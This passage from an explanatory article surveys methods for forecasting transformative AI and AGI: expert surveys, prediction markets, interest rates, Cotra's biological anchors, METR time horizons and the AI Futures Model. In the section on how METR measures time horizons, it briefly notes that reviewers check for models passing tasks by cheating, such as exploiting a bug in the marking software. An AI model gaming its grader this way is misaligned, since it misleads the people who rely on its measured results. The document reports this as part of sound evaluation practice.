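The panel also estimated how AI's effect on society by 2040 would rank on a ten-level scale, a question closer to transformative AI. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave a 24% chance to level 9 and 11% to level 10, or a 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040. Their answers to the AGI question give an overall chance of only 20% (0.8 × 25%) that AGI will arrive by 2039.

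The two answers are compatible if AI can transform society before it meets the panel's demanding definition of AGI. But the 35% is an average, which a minority of high answers can pull up, while the 20% comes from medians, so the experts' views may differ by less than 15 points.

### Asking what other people will think

The AGI question is also unusual because panellists estimated when more than half of the panel would agree that a system had met the definition, rather than when a system would first meet it. The institute can therefore settle the question without running tests on every occupation, but a dispute over the definition could delay the date. If a system qualified in 2045 but half of the panel denied it until 2048, the correct answer would be 2048.

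A similar question in the panel's first survey, in mid-2025, led to a mistake. The institute described three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each one at that time as the best match for reality. In the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots in some homes could make coffee and load a dishwasher. In the rapid one, AI could outcompete any software engineer and develop new cures for cancer by itself. The institute reported the answers as probabilities, saying that experts gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

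Critics pointed out that the panellists had predicted shares of a vote, not probabilities. Someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose the slow scenario should answer 30%, whether they are 99% sure or only 51% sure. Similarly, if pollsters expect a candidate to win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning the election may be far higher than 55%. The institute accepted this in December 2025 and revised its report, which now describes the 23% as the share of panellists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. The AGI question avoids this mistake because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree.

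Another criticism was that even the slow scenario required a lot of progress, so panellists who expected less had no option to choose. A co-author of the report replied that those panellists could still choose the slow scenario as the closest match, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached that level. People who disagree about whether a description has already come true will give different dates for it, even if they expect the same future.

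### Metaculus and the markets

The main AGI question on the forecasting website Metaculus asks when a developer will announce a single system that can do all of the following:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it and can send it text, images and audio
- assemble a complicated model car from instructions written for people, when it has suitable robotic equipment
- score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge
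- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

The median was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and colleagues, and about 2033 in early 2026. These dates are much earlier than the surveys', but the criteria are also very different. AI already does well on written tests of knowledge and programming, so assembling the model car may now be the hardest requirement. A system could pass all four tests and still be unable to do many jobs, or it could do nearly all office work and fail because it cannot assemble the car.

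Some economists look for a forecast of transformative AI in real interest rates (rates after inflation). People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon or to die, so borrowers would have to offer them higher rates. A simplified version of the standard formula is r = ρ + γg + d, where ρ measures impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, and d is the yearly risk of extinction. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, growth is 2% and the risk of extinction is zero, the interest rate is 3%. Expected growth of 30% would raise it to 31%. The US government has paid a few per cent at most on its long-term inflation-protected bonds this century, which suggests that investors as a group don't expect such growth soon. But the formula assumes that savers will share in the growth. Workers who expect AI to eliminate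 their wages might save more so that they own some capital before that happens, which would keep rates down. Investors may also know less about AI than the people in the surveys, so low rates are better evidence of what investors believe than of when transformative AI will arrive.

### Who answers, and what they are expert in

People with a special interest in AGI tend to give early dates in surveys. In 2012 and 2013, when many researchers still thought the subject was science fiction, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom found a median estimate of around 2040–2050 for high-level machine intelligence. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that only 29 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents were among the 100 most-cited authors in AI. The largest group, 72 people, came from a conference on AGI and was also the most willing to take part.

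More recent examples have the same problem. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) collected answers from 421 people who chose to take part in an open survey. The research group Epoch AI described them, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040. In February 2026, 59 people attending a meeting on existential risk gave a median of 2033 for AI that could automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. Someone who thinks such AI is a century away has less reason to work on its dangers or attend the meeting. Leaders of AI companies are also an unusual group, and some of them expect AGI within one to four years, according to Sarma and colleagues.

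Grace's surveys have a better sample. In 2023 her team wrote to about 20,000 researchers, paid those who took part, and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 15% replied, which leaves room for bias, but not all the known biases make the date too early. Grace and colleagues found that respondents with a first degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner than the others, and AI Impacts reports that such researchers were only 84% as likely as average to respond. A fully representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

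Publishing at a good conference doesn't show that someone can predict when AI research will succeed. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". When AGI arrives also depends on investment, chip supply and other matters that most of these researchers don't study. The differences between answers to the two versions of each question suggest that many respondents had no settled date in mind and worked one out when asked.

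Skill in general forecasting does not seem to change AGI timelines much. Superforecasters and AI experts differed by only three years on the panel's AGI question, a much smaller gap than those produced by wording in Grace's surveys. General forecasting skill has not helped with short-term predictions either. Benchmark results improved faster than most panellists expected, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated recent progress by more than AI experts had.

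Researchers may be more reliable when they describe what they have seen. The 2023 survey asked them how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Grace and colleagues extrapolated each person's rate of progress, and the median projection reached human level in 19 years, or about 2042. This is fairly close to the 24 years that respondents gave when asked directly about every task, and far below the 93 years they gave for every occupation. The projection covers one area at a time and assumes that progress won't speed up, although 60% of respondents said that their area had moved faster in the second half of their time in it. It also relies on each researcher's judgement of how far away human-level performance is.

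## How is a date worked out from computing power?

Unlike Moravec, later forecasters usually ask when a developer could afford to train a transformative system, not when a computer could run one. Their method replaces one guess about a date with several guesses about quantities, and people can check some of those within a few years.

The forecaster estimates how much computation the training would take with existing algorithms, how fast the amount a developer can afford is growing, and how fast better algorithms are reducing the amount needed. The forecast date is when the falling requirement meets the rising supply. The usual unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single addition or multiplication. The numbers are so large that it is easier to work in orders of magnitude:

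years = gap in orders of magnitude ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

The gap is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the computation required to the computation used now. The yearly gain is the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which effective compute grows each year through higher spending, cheaper hardware and better algorithms.

GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Suppose that a transformative system would take 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is 3 × 10¹¹ times as much, or about 11.5 orders of magnitude more. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it gains 0.56 orders of magnitude a year, and closing the gap takes about 21 years, until 2041. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, it gains 1.03 orders of magnitude a year, and closing the gap takes about 11 years, until 2031.

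A tenfold error in the requirement moves the first of these dates by less than two years and the second by about one, so it matters fairly little, as with Moravec's and Kurzweil's thresholds.

### The biological anchors report

The best-known forecast of this kind is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. It estimates when training transformative AI (TAI) would become affordable. In a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra described TAI as AI that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now, doubling in about two and a half years.

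Nobody knew how much computation such a system would need, so Cotra looked for comparable quantities in biology, which she called anchors. Most of them start from the human brain, which has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Each synapse passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and twice a second. Her central estimate for the brain was 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, between Moravec's 10¹⁴ and Kurzweil's 10¹⁶. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, because the designs of 2020 seemed less efficient than evolved ones.

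This method uses the brain only to estimate how much computation is needed. Engineers would train an ordinary neural network, similar in design to those of 2020 but much larger, and would not need to know how the brain works or copy its wiring. Emulating a particular brain is a different task and needs its own estimate.

Three of the six anchors are versions of this brain-sized network. Cotra calculated the training computation as

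training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the computation the model performs per second of its experience, and D is the number of training examples it needs. H, the effective horizon length, is how much experience the model needs before its trainers can tell whether it did well. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback in about a second, but one that learns to master an unfamiliar profession might have to practise for months before anyone could judge the result.

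The number of examples depends on the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the network. Cotra's central estimate was 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. If each parameter needs about one example and each example lasts a year (3 × 10⁷ seconds), training takes 10¹⁶ × 3 × 10⁷ × 3 × 10¹⁴, or about 10³⁸ FLOP.

Cotra considered the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. Her short range ran from one second to 17 minutes, her medium range from 17 minutes to 12 days, and her long range from about nine hours to 32 years. Evolution shaped people's ability to learn new skills over years, and AI might need similar training, with long examples, to acquire it. But a model might learn most of what it needs from short examples, then apply it to longer tasks with little extra training.

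The lifetime anchor uses the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, this comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised the estimate a thousandfold because machines learn much less efficiently than children. GPT-3's training text would take a person about a hundred lifetimes to read, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, practised for about 10,000 lifetimes.

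Cotra thought even the higher estimate was too low. AlphaStar had used about 10²³ FLOP, which cost around $1 million. If slightly more computation were enough to transform the economy, some company would probably have paid for it already. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of those up to 10²⁷, which moved the lifetime anchor's median to 10²⁸.

The evolution anchor counts the computation performed by the nervous systems of all animals since the first neurons appeared. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system runs at perhaps 10,000 FLOP per second. With 10²¹ such animals alive at a time for about 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is 10⁴¹ FLOP.

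The genome anchor is based on the fact that human DNA contains the instructions for growing a brain but holds only about 750 megabytes of information. It assumes a model as computationally powerful as the brain-sized network, but with only one parameter for each byte of the genome and training examples that each last years. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a compact network. She found the anchor more plausible as a guide to how much of a normal network's training would need long examples.

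The table shows each anchor's median requirement with 2020 algorithms, its weight in the final forecast, and how quickly Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the requirement.

| Anchor | Training FLOP | Weight | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 3 years |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 years |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years |
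| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2 years |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years |
| More than any anchor | not estimated | 10% | not estimated |

Cotra chose the weights by judgement. She thought there was an 80% chance that the computing power in the long-horizon requirement would be enough, and a 90% chance that the amount in the evolution requirement would be. For the remaining 10%, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

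She then estimated what developers could afford. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and she expected that amount to double every two and a half years. She assumed that the cost of the most expensive training run would be $1 billion by 2025 and would then double every couple of years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output.

For each year, the model calculates the probability that the affordable computation meets the requirement. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) reports the results as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The median is later than the 2041 in the worked example partly because growth slows in Cotra's model. Spending eventually reaches a ceiling, and algorithmic improvement is limited to about a thousandfold for the medium-horizon network. The median is also later because she gave a combined weight of 35% to larger requirements than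 the one in the example. She did not model outside events, such as regulation, that might halt AI research, so the forecast assumes that none occur.

### Why the median moved to 2040

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised the probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. The main reason was that she now thought a less capable system would be enough. She had pictured one that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially in science. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest of science.

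This lower bar also made short training horizons more plausible. An AI that writes code for AI research has plenty of existing code to learn from and can often find out quickly whether its code works. It may not need to master unfamiliar skills as efficiently as humans do, and that need had been Cotra's main reason to expect long training examples that use a lot of computing power.

Cotra also revised her inputs. She had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by almost a factor of ten. She also decided that her simple trends left out some likely sources of faster progress, since profitable AI would attract more investment in research and could do some of the research itself. Deep learning had continued to improve with scale, and scores on some benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters predicted.

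A 2022 discovery by researchers at DeepMind moved her estimate the other way. They found that developers could get better results from the same computing power by training smaller models on more data. Cotra had fixed the size of the network by comparison with the brain, so she now had to assume more data for it, which raised the computing power her model required. Critics thought this showed that she was relying too much on the comparison with the brain, since a more efficient way to train models should bring the date closer.

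Cotra's new forecast gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040 and 60% by 2050. The probability rose by nearly four percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, but by only one point a year in the 2040s. She explained that the rise slows because spending can grow quickly while training runs are cheap, but not once each one costs tens of billions of dollars.

### Whether biology can set the requirement

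Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected biological anchors because the computation needed for a task depends on the algorithm, so the amount a brain uses does not determine how much a differently designed machine would need. Someone who understood intelligence better might build AGI with much less. Yudkowsky also expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant before 2050, because researchers would not spend thirty years waiting for the existing approach to become affordable.

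He also pointed out that forecasters had been making estimates from biology for decades, and their dates kept passing. As Astral Codex Ten retells the argument, a new estimate will still put AGI thirty years away when it is only two years away. A 2020 report with a median of about 2050 fits this pattern. Cotra's side replied that the method would have given about 2050 even if someone had used it in earlier years, so its date does not simply stay thirty years ahead.

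In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, argued that Yudkowsky was mostly attacking assumptions Cotra had not made. Cotra did not claim to know how people would develop transformative AI, or that a date based on computation should settle anyone's overall view. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the specific criticisms but still thought the method could rule out some dates. If even very inefficient training will be affordable this century, it is hard to be confident that transformative AI will arrive later than that.

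This is a good reply to someone who is sure that AI is centuries away. It does less to support a median of 2050 because, as Yudkowsky objects, the computing power actually required could be far below the anchors.

The evolution anchor is easy to criticize because so much of it is arbitrary. The total depends on whether you count only nervous systems or also the chemistry of simple animals, whose DNA might take more computation to simulate than their few neurons. The number of worms alive at once depended on the food supply, not on how many were needed to evolve intelligence. Cotra acknowledged most of these problems and said she had spent less time on this anchor than on any other.

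She used the evolution anchor mainly as an upper limit, and had a good reason to expect AI to need less computation. By her estimate, AlphaStar's entire training used less computation than all the animals alive at one time perform in a second. If machine learning were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been only about as capable as the first jellyfish-like creatures. Even if the evolution anchor were correct, her model would give about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century. The anchor has little effect on her median forecast. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, later found that keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changed the result.

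In a 2020 review, discussed in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, David Roodman criticised the way Cotra combined the anchors, which was to include many different approaches and give each a weight. Cotra treated them as competing hypotheses, so her final distribution covers all their ranges. If they were instead imprecise measurements of the same quantity, the standard method would be to average them, giving more weight to the more precise ones, and the resulting range would be narrower.

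A more general worry is that the model can produce whatever date its user already believes. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, recalled replacing each input in Cotra's spreadsheet with his own estimate and getting a median of about 2030. Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, did something similar in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* and settled on 2030 or earlier for AGI. Critics asked why such people didn't just admit that their intuition came first. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions. The model did at least show which inputs people disagreed about, and several of those can now be measured.

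### The 2020 inputs against recent data

Cotra's forecast of computing power for 2025 was close. A billion dollars at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar would buy 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶. But her growth rates were too low compared with the November 2026 figures in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

| Input | Cotra's assumption in 2020 | Recent estimate |
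|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | 1.3× a year | 1.5× a year since 2023 |
| Cost of the largest training runs | 1.3–1.4× a year after 2025 | 3.5× a year |
| Computation in the largest training runs | about 1.8× a year after 2025 | 5× a year since 2020 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.2–1.4× a year | about 3× a year |

The largest error so far is in Cotra's estimate of how fast algorithms improve. She relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can directly improve performance on an image test but can't yet test a transformative system. Astral Codex Ten argues that she should have assumed faster progress instead, because the image test was easy by 2020 and efficiency improves faster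 on difficult tasks, where more improvements remain to be found. Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this input.

At 3× a year, algorithms improve a thousandfold in a little over six years. For the medium-horizon network, Cotra expected that much improvement to take at least twenty years and set the limit at about a thousandfold by 2100. Developers may already have reached that limit.

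The threefold estimate is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of between three and four times a year, but they do not all measure the same thing. Epoch AI estimated the computation needed to train a model to a given level, while *The Price of Progress* (2025) used the cost of running models after training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that training efficiency may be improving tenfold a year or more, and that different statistical assumptions can change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. Much of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher figure for matching abilities that earlier models already had. The forecast needs the rate at which algorithms help developers reach new abilities, which could be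 slower than the rate of catching up.

If algorithms have become 3× more efficient each year, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. This is ten times the lifetime anchor's median, yet world economic growth has not risen tenfold, so Cotra was probably right to give that anchor little weight. Grok 4's total is about 2 orders of magnitude below the short-horizon requirement and about 5.4 below the medium-horizon one. If training compute keeps growing 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3×, effective compute will grow by about 1.2 orders of magnitude a year and reach the medium-horizon requirement around 2030.

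Training computation may not keep growing so fast. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from about 6× in 2023. The largest developers have outpaced the supply by taking a bigger share of it. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, they could take a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more on how many chips the world makes. If training computation grew at 2.5× a year from the start of the calculation, the date would move from about 2030 to late 2031. The delay is short because less than half of the original gap remains and algorithms would still be improving.

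Cotra's assumption that more computation would keep producing better AI has held up well. Alexander notes that by early 2026 no new approach of the kind Yudkowsky expected had replaced deep learning. But Yudkowsky's expectation that AGI would come well before 2050 now looks better than Cotra's original median, though his reason for it was different.

### Adding gradual automation

In Cotra's 2020 model, AI has no effect on its own development before the requirement is met. In a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, AI automates work gradually. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of cognitive tasks, including research on chips and algorithms. This automation also raises output and attracts investment, so effective compute grows faster and AI can do still more of the work.

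This requires a second threshold, so the forecaster has to estimate the computation needed to automate 20% of cognitive work as well as all of it. In Davidson's main forecast, about three and a half years pass between the two. Like Cotra, he assumed that algorithms similar to those of 2020 would be good enough for AGI with enough computation, so anyone who thinks it needs a major breakthrough should expect a later date.

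Davidson's changes moved the median from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten. In 2025 the analyst John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into the same model and got 2030. Correcting the growth rates therefore moved the date more (13 years) than adding automation did (ten years).

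## How is a date worked out from the tasks AI can already do?

A forecaster can measure how fast AI is improving at the work it can already do and extend the trend, instead of estimating how much computation a transformative system would need. Ordinary test scores don't work well for this because they stop at 100%, and a model often reaches that score long before it could replace anyone. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks AI can complete, has no upper limit because a task can always be longer.

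### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, which gives a very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If there are no reliable times for a task, an expert estimates its length. The AI model then attempts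 each task several times, and software marks each attempt as a pass or fail. Reviewers look for passes the model got by cheating, for example by exploiting a bug in the marking software.

The model's success rate usually falls as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to the results. METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling assumptions, gives a formula that can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

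Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes people time t. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The constant β controls how steeply success falls with length. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% time horizon:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. These numbers are close to METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026. A model can therefore have an even chance of completing a task that takes a person 12 hours and still fail a fifth of the tasks that take a person a little over an hour.

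The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long the AI takes, which is usually several times less than a person would need. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and a model's chances on individual tasks vary widely. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

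### How fast the horizon is growing

The March 2025 paper found that the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) revised the estimates using 228 tasks, and raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the estimates again with harder tasks. It put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours.

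| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, original or revised tasks | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 4.6× |
| Since 2023, revised tasks | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024, original tasks | 109 days | 10× |
| Since 2024, revised tasks | 89 days | 17× |
| November 2026 update | about 110 days | 10× |

Growth has clearly been faster since 2024 than before, but the exact rate depends on which tasks METR includes. The January revision lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the recent trend steeper without any new model coming out. The November rate is slower than the 89-day one, but METR measured it on different tasks, so the difference doesn't show that progress slowed during 2026.

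*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January revision, argues that growth of 10× a year won't last. Developers have recently put much more computation into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeded. They could increase this quickly while it was a small part of their spending, but once it is a large part, it can't grow much faster than their total budget. The post therefore predicts that horizons will return to a slower pace of growth in 2026 or 2027. The November figure doesn't show a slowdown yet.

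A tenfold increase in task length may also add more difficulty at some points on the scale than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes, so models crossed the easy stretch soon after 2023, and part of the growth since then may be less impressive than it looks. The easy stretch can't explain the later growth from one hour to 27 hours.

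### From a horizon to a date

If the doubling time stays constant, the calculation is the same as for an exponential curve in computing power:

wait = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ present horizon)

A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours. That is 74 times as long as 27 hours, or 6.2 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, all of them would take about 22 months, and AI would have an even chance of completing a year's worth of software work by autumn 2028. At the older rate of seven months per doubling, this would take about 43 months, until mid-2030.

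| Required 50% horizon | Doublings from 27 hours | Months at 3.6 each | Months at 7 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A work-week (40 hours) | 0.6 | 2 | 4 |
| A work-month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 | 18 |
| A work-year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 | 43 |
| Three work-years (6,000 hours) | 7.8 | 28 | 55 |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 11.5 | 42 | 81 |

Estimates of the present horizon are very uncertain, but errors in them affect the date less than errors in the growth rate. When Opus 4.6 came out, METR's tasks were nearly too easy for it. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval for the model's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 12 times the bottom, a difference of only 13 months of growth at the November rate.

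The human times are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in the January set and estimated the rest. METR's analysis found that four out of five such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that plausible errors of this kind could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about four months of growth, but never changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. One untested possibility is that METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, which would make those tasks look too short and could mean that the real doubling time is different.

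*Against the METR graph*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, says models may have seen some of the tasks in training. METR checked this by leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. For most models the 50% horizon changed by 5–10%, but for Opus 4.6 it fell from 12 hours to just over seven. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 did well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. Even if Opus 4.6 had seen the answers, the correction would be less than one doubling of the horizon.

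The required success rate matters more. METR finds that 50% and 80% horizons grow at about the same rate, so a forecaster who requires 80% extends the same trend from a lower starting point. If the 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% one, as in the example with β = 0.6, reaching a work-year horizon takes 3.3 more doublings, which lengthens the wait from 22 months to 34.

### How long a task would be enough?

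An AI that can do a year-long task cannot necessarily automate a job. METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not be enough. The people it times are new to the task, like a freelance contractor on the first day, and an employee who knows the project could do the same work much faster. The tasks cover only a few technical fields. They also have clear instructions and answers that software can check, while most jobs involve other people and less clearly defined goals. A longer horizon on the same kinds of task would not remove these problems.

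Forecasters therefore have to guess which horizon corresponds to automation. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project forecasts when the Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In early 2026 he cut the 80% horizon he requires for it from three years to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his estimated doubling time of four months, the change brings the date forward by about six months.

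Full automation may require AI to handle projects of any length, which an exponential trend would never reach. Anyone who expects full automation in this sense must expect the doublings to come faster over time. Later doublings could plausibly be easier than earlier ones, because a person who can manage a five-year project may need few new skills to manage a ten-year one.

Small differences in this assumption have large effects. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches a work-year after 17 months and becomes infinite after 36. If each doubling takes 10% longer instead, the horizon reaches a work-year after 29 months and a 40-year career after six years, and it never becomes infinite. METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity,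 but the doublings could still speed up later.

### Three ways to place the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Model is an attempt to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive despite this difficulty. It simulates the growth of effective compute, including the help that AI gives to AI research, and predicts that the Automated Coder will arrive when effective compute reaches a certain level, which nobody can observe directly. The original version inferred that level from time horizons alone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other methods in August 2026. Each author weights the three methods, and the model combines them.

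The revenue method uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The leading AI developer's yearly revenue has so far risen tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index, which takes about a year at the August rate of progress. The forecaster guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder, then finds the corresponding index score. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on the share of computing power the company uses to serve customers.

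The authors prefer the method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Its main advantage is that they have a clearer idea of what uplift an Automated Coder would provide than of its time horizon or its maker's revenue. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the gain is uplift minus 1. A simple version of the method assumes that this gain grows exponentially:

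wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were a current uplift of 2, a gain that doubles every five months, and a required uplift of 20. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings. These take about 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

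| Inputs | Wait from mid-August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift is already 4 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.2 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Uplift of 32 needed | 25 months | September 2028 |

Even if the requirement were wrong by more than half, the date would move by only a few months. The present uplift affects the date more, and it is hard to measure. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the average answer rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 doubled every two months. The authors lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the company's newest model was unusually good for its release date. They also think employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. If employees always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, the doubling time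 is still correct, but the starting point is too high and the date too early.

Controlled trials give much lower numbers. In METR's trial of early-2025 tools, experienced programmers working on their own projects took 19% longer when they could use AI. A later METR study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thinks this is too low, because the people who benefit most from AI were less willing to join a study that required some work without it. The programmers in the trials were also not Anthropic employees using the company's newest models, so exaggeration can't account for the whole difference between 1.2 and 4. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is his judgement of how much of that difference to believe.

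The full model gives similar answers whichever of the three methods it uses. Kokotajlo was struck by this and became somewhat more confident in his median forecast of November 2027, though the project has since replaced that date with an earlier one. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that fitted their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results first. All three methods also rely on the same forecast of effective compute, so an error in it would affect them all.

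### A model without time horizons

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, by Thomas Kwa, describes an alternative to the AI Futures Model with 8 parameters instead of 33. Kwa's main complaint about the larger model was that its forecasts depend heavily on whether later doublings of the time horizon get easier. Changing that one parameter could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa doubted that anyone could estimate the parameter well, because time horizons are too poorly defined, and left time horizons out of the simpler model.

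The simpler model predicts f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People do the rest. AI finishes its share so quickly that only the human part limits the pace, which gives

speed-up of research labour = 1 / (1 − f)

Automating half of the tasks doubles the pace, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026, which would multiply the pace by 1.33 to 2.

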